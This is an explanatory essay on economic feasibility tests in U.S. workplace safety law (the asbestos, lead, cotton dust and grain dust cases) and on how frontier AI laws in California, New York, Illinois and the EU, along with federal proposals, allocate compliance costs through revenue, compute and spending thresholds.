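# Economic feasibility tests in the safety regulation of frontier AI developers

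## What is an economic feasibility test?

Under an economic feasibility test, a regulator asks whether the companies covered by a safety rule could pay for it and stay in business. The regulator estimates the cost of compliance and compares it with what the companies earn and own. The test does not consider whether the rule's benefits justify its cost. In the United States, regulators use the test mostly in workplace safety and pollution law. Its best-known source is the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires the Secretary of Labor to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), an agency of the Labor Department, writes the standards.

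The law professor David Driesen illustrates the test with a hypothetical in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011). An industry exposes its workers to a carcinogen, and a rule requiring it to spend 10 million dollars would save one person from a painful death from cancer. Suppose the industry makes televisions and sells a million sets a year. Adding 10 dollars to the price of each set would cover a year's cost. Driesen calls a cost spread this way insignificant and the rule feasible. If the same 10 million dollars would instead shut down much of the industry and put 10,000 people out of work, the rule is infeasible, and a regulator who must follow the test cannot adopt it, even though it costs the same and saves the same life.

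The two cases differ in who bears the cost. Driesen argues that a cost spread over many customers almost always does little harm to any one of them, while a cost concentrated on a small group can do harm comparable to a serious illness. He admits that rejecting the second rule is a value judgment, and that someone who puts human life first could rationally let the industry close. The example also assumes that television makers can recover the whole cost from their customers. If buyers refused to pay 10 dollars more, the makers would have to cover the cost out of profit, and the conclusion would depend on how much profit they had.

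In a white paper for the Center for Progressive Regulation (2004), Driesen sets out the procedure. The regulator identifies techniques that could reduce the hazard, works out how much each would reduce it, and estimates what each would cost. These steps are the same as in a cost-benefit analysis, which compares a rule's total costs with its total benefits, usually in money. The feasibility test differs in the next step, where the regulator compares the cost with the industry's net earnings and the value of its assets. The regulator doesn't have to put a price on death or illness, but still needs evidence that the hazard is serious.

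Passing the test is not in itself a reason to impose a rule. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Textile Mfrs. Inst. v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust in textile mills, established that "feasible" in the 1970 act means "capable of being done". In a footnote, the Court imagined an employer that could easily afford five respirators for a worker whom one would protect equally well, and said OSHA might still have to require only one. Feasibility limits how strict a rule can be, and the rest of the statute determines how close to that limit a regulator must go. The 1970 act requires the standard that "most adequately assures" workers' health, so OSHA has to go as far as feasibility allows. Driesen calls this requirement, the strictest protection short of widespread plant closures, the feasibility principle. Other statutes require only "reasonably available" technology, and under those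 a regulator may demand much less than the industry could afford.

### Technological and economic feasibility

American courts distinguish technological feasibility, which is whether the required measure exists or can be developed in time, from economic feasibility, which is whether the regulated companies can pay for it and stay in business. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the Harvard Law Review, explains that OSHA may rely on a technology even if no company uses it yet, as long as someone has conceived it and industry could refine and distribute it before the deadline.

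A measure can be technologically feasible but not economically feasible, or the reverse. When OSHA wrote its cotton dust rule, a union wanted a limit of 100 micrograms per cubic meter of air. OSHA refused because the mills had no technique that would reach it. The agency also doubted that dust controls in weaving would work "even with massive expenditures by the industry". Under the second television rule, by contrast, the industry knows how to comply but cannot afford to. If the technology is missing, the question of cost may never come up. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest of *United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC v. Marshall* (1980), a challenge to OSHA's lead rule, a federal appeals court sent back the requirements for pigment makers and for bronze and brass smelters because OSHA had cited no evidence that the technology would work. The court did not consider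 whether those industries could afford it.

In practice, technological feasibility has also limited OSHA's standards more than economic feasibility has. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* examines four standards, for cadmium, butadiene, hexavalent chromium and silica, and reports that technological feasibility determined how strict each one was. For chromium, OSHA proposed a limit of 1 microgram but settled on 5, because ventilation and similar controls could not reach the lower figure in a substantial number of industries. The technological limit was partly OSHA's own choice, since the agency does not count respirators when it assesses what technology can achieve. Even so, these cases are a reason not to assume that affordability is usually what limits safety rules.

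### Three other ways to treat cost

A legislature can tell the regulator to ignore cost. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set national air-quality standards at the level that protects public health, whatever the expense. Such provisions are important but rare, according to the Center for Progressive Regulation.

A second possibility is to weigh cost against benefit. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis differ on which decision rule to apply. Driesen distinguishes those who want benefits to exceed costs, those who want regulation set at the level of strictness where one more dollar of cost brings exactly one more dollar of benefit, and those who object only when costs grossly exceed benefits.

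British law requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The presumption is that they must act, and cost excuses them only when it is grossly disproportionate to the risk reduced. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a staff guide from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is clearly disproportionate, but that the same sum would clearly be proportionate if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

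Applied to Driesen's two television rules, the four approaches come out as follows.

| Approach | Rule that adds 10 dollars to each set | Rule of equal cost that closes much of the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore cost | Adopt | Adopt |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Reject, if the regulator values a life at less than 10 million dollars | Reject, for the same reason |
| ALARP | Adopt, unless 10 million dollars is grossly disproportionate to one life | Same answer |
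| Economic feasibility | Adopt | Reject |

Only the feasibility test gives different results for the two rules. The cost-benefit row relies on Driesen's 2011 statement that 10 million dollars was above the range agencies typically used to value a life. It also assumes that the analyst counts only what the industry spends. An analyst who included the harm of 10,000 lost jobs would rate the second rule worse than the first.

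The ALARP row follows from HSE's instruction to its inspectors not to consider a company's size, finances or ability to afford a measure, which HSE says keeps the playing field level. This makes ALARP nearly the opposite of a feasibility test. Under ALARP, any British company, rich or poor, can refuse a measure that buys too little safety for the money but must take one that buys enough. Under a feasibility test, a company can refuse a measure because its industry can't afford it, but not because the measure is poor value for money.

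American officials have confused feasibility with cost-benefit analysis. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations, held in the 1970s that judging economic feasibility meant weighing all relevant costs and benefits. In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), OSHRC noted that the Supreme Court had since interpreted "feasible" to exclude such weighing. Scholars still dispute which of the four approaches serves the public best.

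### What frontier AI developers would have to pay for

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law sets its own threshold. The feasibility clause in the 1970 act covers toxic materials and harmful physical agents in workplaces, so it applies to these companies only by analogy. Driesen frames his principle in terms of plant closures because most environmental rules govern factories. For other activities, he suggests in a footnote, one could ask how strict a rule can become before companies widely abandon the activity. In AI, the activity would be training and releasing frontier models, which a company such as Google could give up without closing, since it would still have its search engine.

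Most proposals for regulating frontier AI combine some of four requirements: tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, security for model weights, and delayed release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), an early and widely shared case for regulation, proposed versions of several of them. Under its proposals, developers would test whether a model could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, or could evade human control, and outside experts would also examine the model. The results would determine whether the developer could release the model and with what restrictions, if any.

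These requirements cost money in different ways. Capability tests and audits use specialists' time and computing power, and a developer can budget for them much as a manufacturer budgets for inspections. Security is a larger and more continuous expense. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model, so protecting them means guarding data centers, restricting staff access and accepting slower research. Delay requires almost no spending, but the developer loses the revenue that the model would have earned in the meantime, plus any customers who leave for a rival. A regulator who counted only spending would therefore record a six-month delay as nearly free. HSE's inspectors avoid that mistake in their own field by counting lost productivity and temporary shutdowns as part of the sacrifice, along with the price of equipment.

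Whether frontier developers can afford safety may therefore depend on the requirement. A company might easily pay for every test on the list but be unable to survive a year without a new product. Some requirements could also prove technologically infeasible before their cost was even considered. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought frontier models would probably also warrant stricter practices, such as risk assessments before training, but described those practices as nascent and in need of further development.

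Few companies would bear the cost of regulating frontier AI developers. As of October 2026, the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, with DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Xiaomi prominent in China. In the 1970s, by contrast, 353 cotton mills replied to a trade association's survey about dust controls.

### Three choices in designing a test

A legislature that wanted an economic feasibility test for AI would have to decide what unit to test. OSHA applies an industry-wide test, asking whether the industry as a whole would survive and stay competitive. Under a per-firm test, the regulator asks whether a particular company can afford to comply. Pollution law sometimes comes close to this, when regulators set limits in a permit for a single facility, such as the Alaskan zinc mine discussed in the Center for Progressive Regulation paper. An industry-wide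 test also requires the regulator to define the industry, and Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, the critics Driesen is answering, object that a regulator can change the result by changing the definition. This problem would arise with AI, because a regulator could measure Google's ability to pay by its AI work alone or by the whole of its parent company, Alphabet.

The legislature would also have to decide what to do about marginal firms, those so close to unprofitability that an added cost could close them. When OSHA issued the cotton dust rule, it expected some marginal employers to shut down rather than comply. Driesen's white paper defends this approach, arguing that a few poorly managed firms should not hold down the standard for everyone else. The argument is weaker for a young AI company that loses money because it is spending ahead of its revenue, which is not obviously bad management.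 A legislature could offer such a company a variance, which is permission to meet a different requirement or a later deadline. But the company with the least money would then be under looser rules than its richer rivals, even though it may be running the same risks.

Market structure complicates both decisions. Driesen concedes that if a rule bankrupts a significant part of an industry, competition may weaken, and prices may rise more and for longer than they usually do after regulation. He doubts that economists can reliably predict by how much. Losing ten of several hundred cotton mills would probably have made little difference to yarn buyers. If one of five American frontier developers gave up, a fifth of the American developers would be gone, but a regulator could still truthfully report that the industry had survived.

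## What do frontier AI laws say today about the cost of compliance?

Legislators have so far dealt with the cost of frontier AI rules by choosing in advance which companies will bear it. Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois reserve the more expensive duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union bases its threshold on computing power. The California and Illinois acts do not require an agency to find that developers can afford a duty before imposing it, and they do not excuse a developer that cannot pay. New York took most of its text from California's act but also gave a state agency power to write further rules.

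### Three state laws and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to anyone who trains or starts to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). A developer above that threshold is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

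Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. It describes how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a weapon that could kill or injure more than 50 people, and how they protect unreleased model weights and use outside evaluators. They review the framework every year, and every three months they normally send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models. Large developers face fines of up to 1 million dollars per violation. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller developers, so one that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing that fine.

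The California legislature mentioned cost in the act's findings, saying it wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed. It also called for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", a standard that does not depend on the developer's resources.

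The act comes closest to addressing ability to pay in a clause on future updates. Each year from January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a large developer so that it applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". The phrase concerns which companies the law should cover and doesn't limit what the law can require of them. The department must also consider whether a company could tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. A single revenue figure meets both criteria fairly well, while a study of each company's finances would meet them poorly.

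New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough. She objected more to its vagueness than to its expense, but the amendments she negotiated changed the financial criteria the law uses to classify companies. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the original test as 10^26 operations plus more than $100 million in computing costs. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds instead. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million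 for each later one. It exempts universities doing academic research, regardless of their funding.

Illinois went further than California and New York in July 2026 by requiring a yearly independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers must hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first cross the revenue threshold if that is later. The act uses California's thresholds and New York's penalties.

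The EU AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, explains that Article 51 presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Such models carry heavier obligations (DLA Piper, 2025). A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, regardless of the developer's finances. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models narrows the systemic risks to weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

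### Developers set much of their own bill

OSHA sets limits that employers must meet, so somebody has to ask whether employers can afford them. The state AI laws mostly leave the level of protection to the developer. California requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" reducing catastrophic risk, but doesn't specify how many tests the company must run or how well it must guard its model weights. A company short of money can write a modest framework. It must follow the framework it publishes, but it can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York is a little more demanding because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. In both states the company makes the first judgment about what it can afford, which is probably why the legislatures saw no need for a feasibility clause.

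The laws also avoid delay, which could be the largest cost. A developer must publish its report before or when it releases a model, so it never has to wait for approval. All three laws cover testing and weight security, but mainly as subjects the framework has to address. Audits are the exception, because Illinois requires developers to buy one even if they otherwise wouldn't.

Illinois regulates how a developer buys its audit. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, judges whether the developer has substantially complied, and assesses its internal controls. The developer still has some influence over the price, because much of the auditor's work is checking whether the developer follows its own framework, and a shorter framework should take less time to audit.

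A shortage of auditors could be a bigger obstacle than their fees. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits, but only from 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, according to the California Assembly's *SB 53*, a committee analysis of that version. The final act has no audit requirement. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a federal proposal by OpenAI, Khan (2026) doubts that a pool of qualified auditors meaningfully exists today. She suggests that government staff could examine the five or so frontier developers instead, perhaps sooner and more independently. If she is right about the shortage, even a developer with plenty of money could struggle to meet the Illinois deadline, and the problem would be close to one of technological feasibility.

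New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the law. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its "pro rata" share, and Illinois makes no exception for hardship. Neither law specifies how to calculate the shares. If the agencies divided the cost equally among five developers, a company just over the revenue threshold would pay as much as Google, whereas dividing it by revenue would tie the charge to ability to pay. The choice matters more than it would in an industry with hundreds of companies, because each share is larger. The Illinois penalty for failing to file is only 1,000 dollars a day, or 365,000 dollars a year, on top of any assessments owed.

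### What a revenue line measures

The 500 million dollar threshold is a crude ability-to-pay rule. The legislature assumes that a company with that much annual revenue can afford the duties, and that a company with less should not have to. Nobody then needs to estimate compliance costs or examine a balance sheet. For a company at the threshold, the maximum California fine equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A hypothetical 2 million dollar audit would take 0.4 percent of that company's revenue, and 0.004 percent of the revenue of a company with 50 billion dollars. On numbers like these, the assumption that companies above the threshold can afford to comply looks safe, at least for the duties in force.

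Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can spend. A start-up that had raised 3 billion dollars and trained a model above 10^26 operations, but not yet sold anything, could easily pay for an audit, yet the state laws would exempt it. A rival with 600 million dollars in sales and a billion in losses would owe the full set of duties even though it might be close to failure. The laws handle corporate groups better. They add in the revenue of any company that controls the developer, so all of Alphabet's revenue counts when they are applied to Google's AI work. However, they don't count the wealth of an investor without control, or the assets of a parent company that has few sales.

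A developer's duties also increase abruptly at 500 million dollars in revenue. California requires a developer with 499 million dollars to issue a short report with each model and give notice of serious incidents, while one with 501 million must also provide the framework, the annual review, the quarterly summaries and an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns. Illinois adds the audit. A company that first passed 500 million dollars in 2028 would become a large developer on January 1, 2029, and its audit duty would begin that April. At present it is probably not worth staying under the threshold on purpose, since few companies would give up sales to save the price of an audit. That would change if a legislature attached an expensive duty to the same threshold. Security measures costing 100 million dollars a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that had just crossed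 it, while a competitor just below would pay nothing.

As computing gets cheaper, small companies will cross the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, and the revenue threshold will then exempt them from most duties. Maldonado reports that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above the computing threshold, and that the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Better methods also let developers reach the same capability with less computing, for example through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. A company that stays below 10^26 operations this way falls outside all three state laws, whatever its revenue.

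A dollar threshold on training costs can exclude dangerous models as computing gets cheaper. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, gained a condition that a covered model cost at least 100 million dollars in computing, because critics expected cheaper computing to bring too many models under the law. Under that condition, a model that costs 120 million dollars to train today could fall outside the law once the price drops below 100 million, even though it would be just as dangerous. New York's original bill would have had the same problem. The revenue threshold does not depend on training costs, but it was not designed to measure danger, and a company with little revenue may eventually be able to build a very dangerous model.

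### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some of these problems come from basing a law's coverage on the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that a frontier law should base its coverage on facts about the company. They offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

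Ball and Ramakrishnan's case against computing thresholds begins with OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, the same month as the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it performed better with more computing power during use, which a training threshold doesn't count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training computation is hard to define. For instance, a legislature would have to decide whether to count the computing that produced synthetic training data, or a run that failed and had to restart. The state acts count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but leave both of those questions open.

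Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some of the danger doesn't come from any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. They think frontier developers are more like banks than drug makers, two industries that American law already treats differently for a similar reason. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a sound financial product risky.

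In their view, a high spending threshold would spare start-ups, reduce the pressure toward a concentrated market, and let a government with few AI experts focus on the companies that matter. It should also need updating less often, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do. Another advantage, which they don't discuss, is that regulating companies rather than models gives the regulator accounts to examine, which an economic feasibility test requires.

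Ball and Ramakrishnan are confident that regulators could stop a developer from dividing its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Courts and regulators have long experience of treating related companies as one, and with so few developers, such a split would be easy to spot. California's affiliate clause already counts related companies' revenue together. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less sure what to do if dangerous capabilities spread to many companies behind the frontier. They think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary but perhaps not adequate, and they admit they have no very good answer for the other companies. That is a serious gap for anyone using company size to decide who must pay for safety, because the companies left out could be numerous and poor.

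The state laws are hybrids in Ball and Ramakrishnan's terms. A model brings its developer under the law, and the developer's revenue determines the extent of its duties. Many of those duties concern the company's general conduct, including its internal governance and security.

### Federal proposals

Federal proposals differ on which financial measure to use. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, follows California's definition, according to Maldonado. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI promised to avoid "unnecessary barriers for startups" but, as Khan points out, did not define the threshold. An August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least 100 million dollars on training in the past year. ARI's *Responsible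 Innovation at the Frontier* describes the intended targets as "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers".

Three hypothetical companies illustrate how much the choice matters. The first is a start-up with no revenue that spends 2 billion dollars a year on AI research, including 1 billion on training. The second is a software company with 600 million dollars in revenue that spends 150 million on training and has a total research budget well under 1 billion. Both have trained models using more than 10^26 operations. The third has 300 million dollars in revenue and spends 40 million on training, but has matched the other two companies' models with only 5 × 10^25 operations.

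| Rule | Start-up with no revenue | Software company | Low-cost developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, full duties | No | Yes | No |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | Yes | No | No |
| ARI | Yes | Yes | No |

The EU's rule is the only one without a dollar figure and the only one that covers the low-cost developer, which has the least money but an equally capable model. Any threshold based on money would either exclude that company or be low enough to include many harmless ones. A spending threshold would identify the start-up that a revenue threshold would miss, because a company that has spent 2 billion dollars must have had that much. But past spending does not show how much money is left, and a start-up that spends at that rate with no sales may have less to spare next year than the software company.

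Khan's main worry about cost is its effect on growing companies. She compares audits and pre-release evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. She argues that OpenAI's blueprint could protect new companies or entrench existing ones, depending on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for compliance. The blueprint settled neither question. Under ARI's plan, government examiners would do the work at first. If private examiners later joined them, developers would pay the fees through a fund run by the regulator, so that no examiner depended directly on the company it examined.

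OpenAI was more specific about delay. Its blueprint would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The deadline would limit the revenue any developer loses while waiting, including developers rich enough to wait much longer. Khan objects that the rule would let developers release models before their evaluations were finished when evaluators were most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. Anthropic's competing proposal, which she mentions briefly, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests, so a developer could lose far more than a few weeks of sales.

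ARI's blueprint is the one that uses the word "feasibility". ARI argues that the state laws do not guarantee that a developer's framework is adequate, so a federal regulator should set minimum standards and raise them over time. Developers would lose the freedom to write a framework they can afford, which raises the question of how much the regulator can require. ARI answers that "Proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it". If one developer shows that a stronger safeguard works, the regulator can require it of everyone in the next round. The regulator may also ask for more than anyone has yet demonstrated.

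This reverses the role of feasibility in the 1970 workplace act, where it is the upper limit on what OSHA can require. The two approaches differ more on cost than on technology, because OSHA can also rely on equipment that no company uses yet. ARI appears to use "proven" to mean that a measure works, and the developer with the most to spend is the most likely to prove an expensive one. The regulator could then make that measure the minimum for every covered developer without first checking whether the others could pay for it.

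## When do courts call a requirement feasible for a whole industry?

American courts call a requirement economically feasible when the regulator has reasonable evidence that the industry could pay for it and go on competing much as before, even if some companies close. Judges developed this test in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly in disputes over workplace dust, because the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires protection "to the extent feasible" without defining the phrase.

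The phrase comes from Senator Javits, who feared that courts might read a House bill as requiring absolute safety. Senator Dominick warned that the Senate committee's draft, applied literally, could "close every business in this nation". Both wanted to rule out impossible demands, but the text Congress passed includes no figure for how much a standard may cost or how many companies it may close.

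Companies and unions can challenge a new OSHA standard in a federal appeals court. The court must accept OSHA's findings if "substantial evidence" supports them, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. Judges therefore check whether OSHA had good enough grounds for saying that an industry can pay, rather than deciding for themselves whether it can.

### The employer that fell behind

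Unions brought the early case that shaped the test because they thought OSHA had been too lenient. In 1972 the Secretary of Labor set a limit of two asbestos fibers per milliliter of air but postponed it until July 1976, with a limit of five fibers in the meantime. The government's research institute for workplace safety had recommended a delay of only two years. The unions argued that the Secretary had no right to consider what the change would cost employers.

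In *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), Judge McGowan of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reasoned that a prohibitively expensive standard is not feasible in the ordinary sense of the word. He added that Congress did not seem to have meant to protect employees "by putting their employers out of business".

McGowan accepted that cost was relevant to feasibility, but he limited how employers could use it to object to a standard. A standard could be feasible even if it was a financial burden, cut into profits, or put a company out of business. His example of such a company was an employer that had lagged behind the rest of its industry in protecting workers and so could not afford to catch up as fast as the others. If that employer's finances could hold back the standard, employers could avoid regulation by neglecting safety.

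McGowan thought feasibility became a more pressing question as the damage spread through an industry, and he counted more than closures as damage. If only a few leading companies could make the changes quickly, the Secretary might have to allow more time so that those companies did not gain market share. The Secretary could also consider whether the industry would lose customers to imports or substitute products. Domestic producers that all face the same new cost can often all raise their prices, but a foreign producer doesn't have to follow OSHA's rules and the maker of a substitute may have no asbestos to control, so either could undercut them.

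Industry witnesses had predicted losses of this kind. The Cry Wolf Project's *Quote* reproduces testimony from March 1972 by Matthew Swetonic of the Asbestos Information Association, a trade group. He expected plants to close if the cost of meeting the two-fiber limit made their products unprofitable or uncompetitive. McGowan did not say whether he believed such forecasts. He called his own examples tentative, though later judges relied on them heavily.

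In a footnote, McGowan described how the problem changes when an industry has very few companies. A year earlier, in a case about car emissions, his court had thought that any of the three major American carmakers could probably get the standards relaxed by failing to meet them, because each was so important to the economy. That carmaker would then have an advantage over rivals that had already installed the controls, which made cars less efficient to run, so the court wanted assurance that all the major producers could comply before the standards took effect. A carmaker that fell behind might therefore be able to hold up the rule for everyone, instead of being allowed to fail as an asbestos company might be.

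The unions did win on the deadline. The Secretary had given every industry until 1976, although one expert had told him that asbestos cement plants could comply almost immediately and that asbestos textile plants would need more than two years. His only explanation was "practical administration". McGowan accepted that separate dates for each employer might be unworkable, but he saw no obvious reason why OSHA could not set one for each industry, and he sent the issue back. He thought the only relevant question was whether an industry could meet its own schedule, unless it competed with an industry given an easier one.

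### What OSHA has to show

OSHA's 1978 lead standard tested these ideas on a much larger scale. It cut the limit on lead in workplace air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic meter. At least 800,000 people in more than 40 industries worked around airborne lead. OSHA gave each industry one to ten years to comply without relying on respirators, depending on what the agency thought that industry could manage.

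Chief Judge Skelly Wright's opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980) began with the tests other judges had used. One court had asked whether a standard threatened "massive dislocation" in an industry, and another whether it put the industry's existence at risk. Under these tests, it is very hard for a company to show that a standard is infeasible. Wright made it somewhat easier by returning to McGowan's concern with competition. He wrote that the practical question was whether the standard threatened an industry's competitive stability, for example by treating some competitors more harshly than others and so concentrating the market. Giving competitors the same deadline was one way to prevent this.

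A court has to compare a requirement's total cost, however large, with the industry's finances and profits and with the likely effect on prices. Eula Bingham, who ran OSHA, made the point about prices more bluntly in a speech to the steelworkers' union shortly before the lead standard came out. She said she did not understand a society that wouldn't pay a dollar more for a battery to save workers' lives. The lead industry's trade association cited the speech as proof that she had made up her mind in advance. The court thought the speech unwise but did not treat it as a reason to overturn the standard.

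Wright also required OSHA to make a reasonable assessment of the likely range of costs and their effect on the industry. He did not expect precision, since the agency may be requiring equipment that nobody has built yet. Rather than collect all the data itself, OSHA can correct a consultant's or a trade group's estimate, for instance by removing costs for companies that already comply. If it says an estimate is too high, it has to explain where the error lies and how large it is.

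Wright then stated the test in the form that other courts adopted. OSHA must show a reasonable likelihood that the costs "will not threaten the existence or competitive structure of an industry", even if they mean disaster for some marginal firms. This is harsher on weak companies than McGowan's version, in which the failing employer was in trouble because it had neglected safety. Wright quoted that passage with approval, but his own test applies whatever the reason a firm is marginal, which might be that it is new or small, or has had a bad year.

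Wright asked so little of OSHA at this stage partly because he saw it as a preliminary test. If OSHA passes, courts presume that the standard is feasible, and employers have to prove otherwise. They can petition the agency for a new rule. An employer facing a citation can argue that no company in its position could afford to comply, or that its own collapse would "wreck the competitive structure of the industry". Wright said these later opportunities greatly eased OSHA's initial burden, but they offer little to a company that cannot pay when its competitors can. The U.S. Supreme Court later noted that Congress specifically excluded economic hardship as a ground for a temporary variance.

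The D.C. Circuit judged each industry separately, so it could uphold most of the lead standard while sending back the parts for pigment makers and some other industries. Approval for battery makers, for example, would not have applied to shipbuilders.

### Cotton dust and the question of profits

OSHA estimated that its cotton dust rule would cost the industry $656.5 million. Cotton companies argued that the industry's ability to afford the rule was not enough to justify it, and that OSHA also had to show that the reduction in risk was worth the money. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to three.

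Justice Brennan's opinion relied on more than the dictionary meaning of "feasible". He wrote that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health above every consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable. When Congress wants an agency to do the weighing, it says so, as in the Flood Control Act of 1936, which approved federal projects if their benefits exceeded their estimated costs.

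Brennan also argued that a cost-benefit requirement would make the feasibility clause redundant. Suppose a cost-benefit analysis supported a dust limit of 1,000 micrograms, while the industry could achieve 500. If OSHA had to satisfy both tests, it would have to set the limit at 1,000, and the feasibility of 500 would have no effect.

The Court said much less about how to judge an industry's finances. It asked only whether the appeals court had badly misapplied the substantial-evidence test in accepting OSHA's evidence, and concluded that it had not. The appeals court had, however, sent the part of the standard covering the cottonseed oil industry back to OSHA, because the agency had not adequately shown that those companies could afford it.

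The Supreme Court left OSHA's finding for the mills in place, so it did not have to rule on a harder case, in which an industry would survive a standard but with lasting damage to its profits. Later judges nevertheless took a rule about profits from a footnote in its opinion, under which a standard is economically feasible if it does not threaten an industry's "long-term profitability and competitiveness". A standard that meets this test is safe from challenge, but it doesn't follow that every standard that threatens long-term profits is infeasible. McGowan had already said that lower profit margins are not enough to make a standard infeasible. An industry in which every company stayed open but earned too little to replace its equipment would fall between one that merely had lower margins and one that did not survive.

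### How OSHA lost on grain dust

OSHA lost on economic feasibility in a case about cleaning up grain dust. Over eight days in December 1977, explosions at American grain facilities killed 59 people and injured 48. Most deaths in such accidents come from secondary explosions, when a small blast shakes settled dust loose and the dust ignites. In 1987, OSHA required grain elevators, the buildings where companies store and move grain, to start cleaning whenever dust reached an eighth of an inch in the most dangerous areas.

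Labor was the largest part of the cost, so the estimate depended on how fast a worker could clean. OSHA assumed 8,100 square feet an hour, a figure it had taken from studies of factory vacuuming and carpet cleaning and reduced for imperfect conditions. The industry said the right figure was 1,000 to 1,500 square feet, which would make the same floor take at least five times as long. Its strongest evidence came from two consulting firms that OSHA had hired, Arthur D. Little and Booz Allen, which had arrived at figures in that range, drawing on visits to 18 grain facilities. A study for the industry, which surveyed 812 facilities and visited 38, produced similar figures.

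In *National Grain and Feed Association v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*, Judge Smith (1989) wrote for the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, that a court lets the agency choose between two equally good bodies of evidence. Here the evidence was not equally good, because OSHA's studies measured how fast someone could push a vacuum over a floor, while the others took account of conditions in real grain elevators. Smith found a significant gap in the evidence, sent the question back to OSHA, and suspended the requirement in the meantime. He did not say that the industry's figure was correct, or even that OSHA had underestimated the cost.

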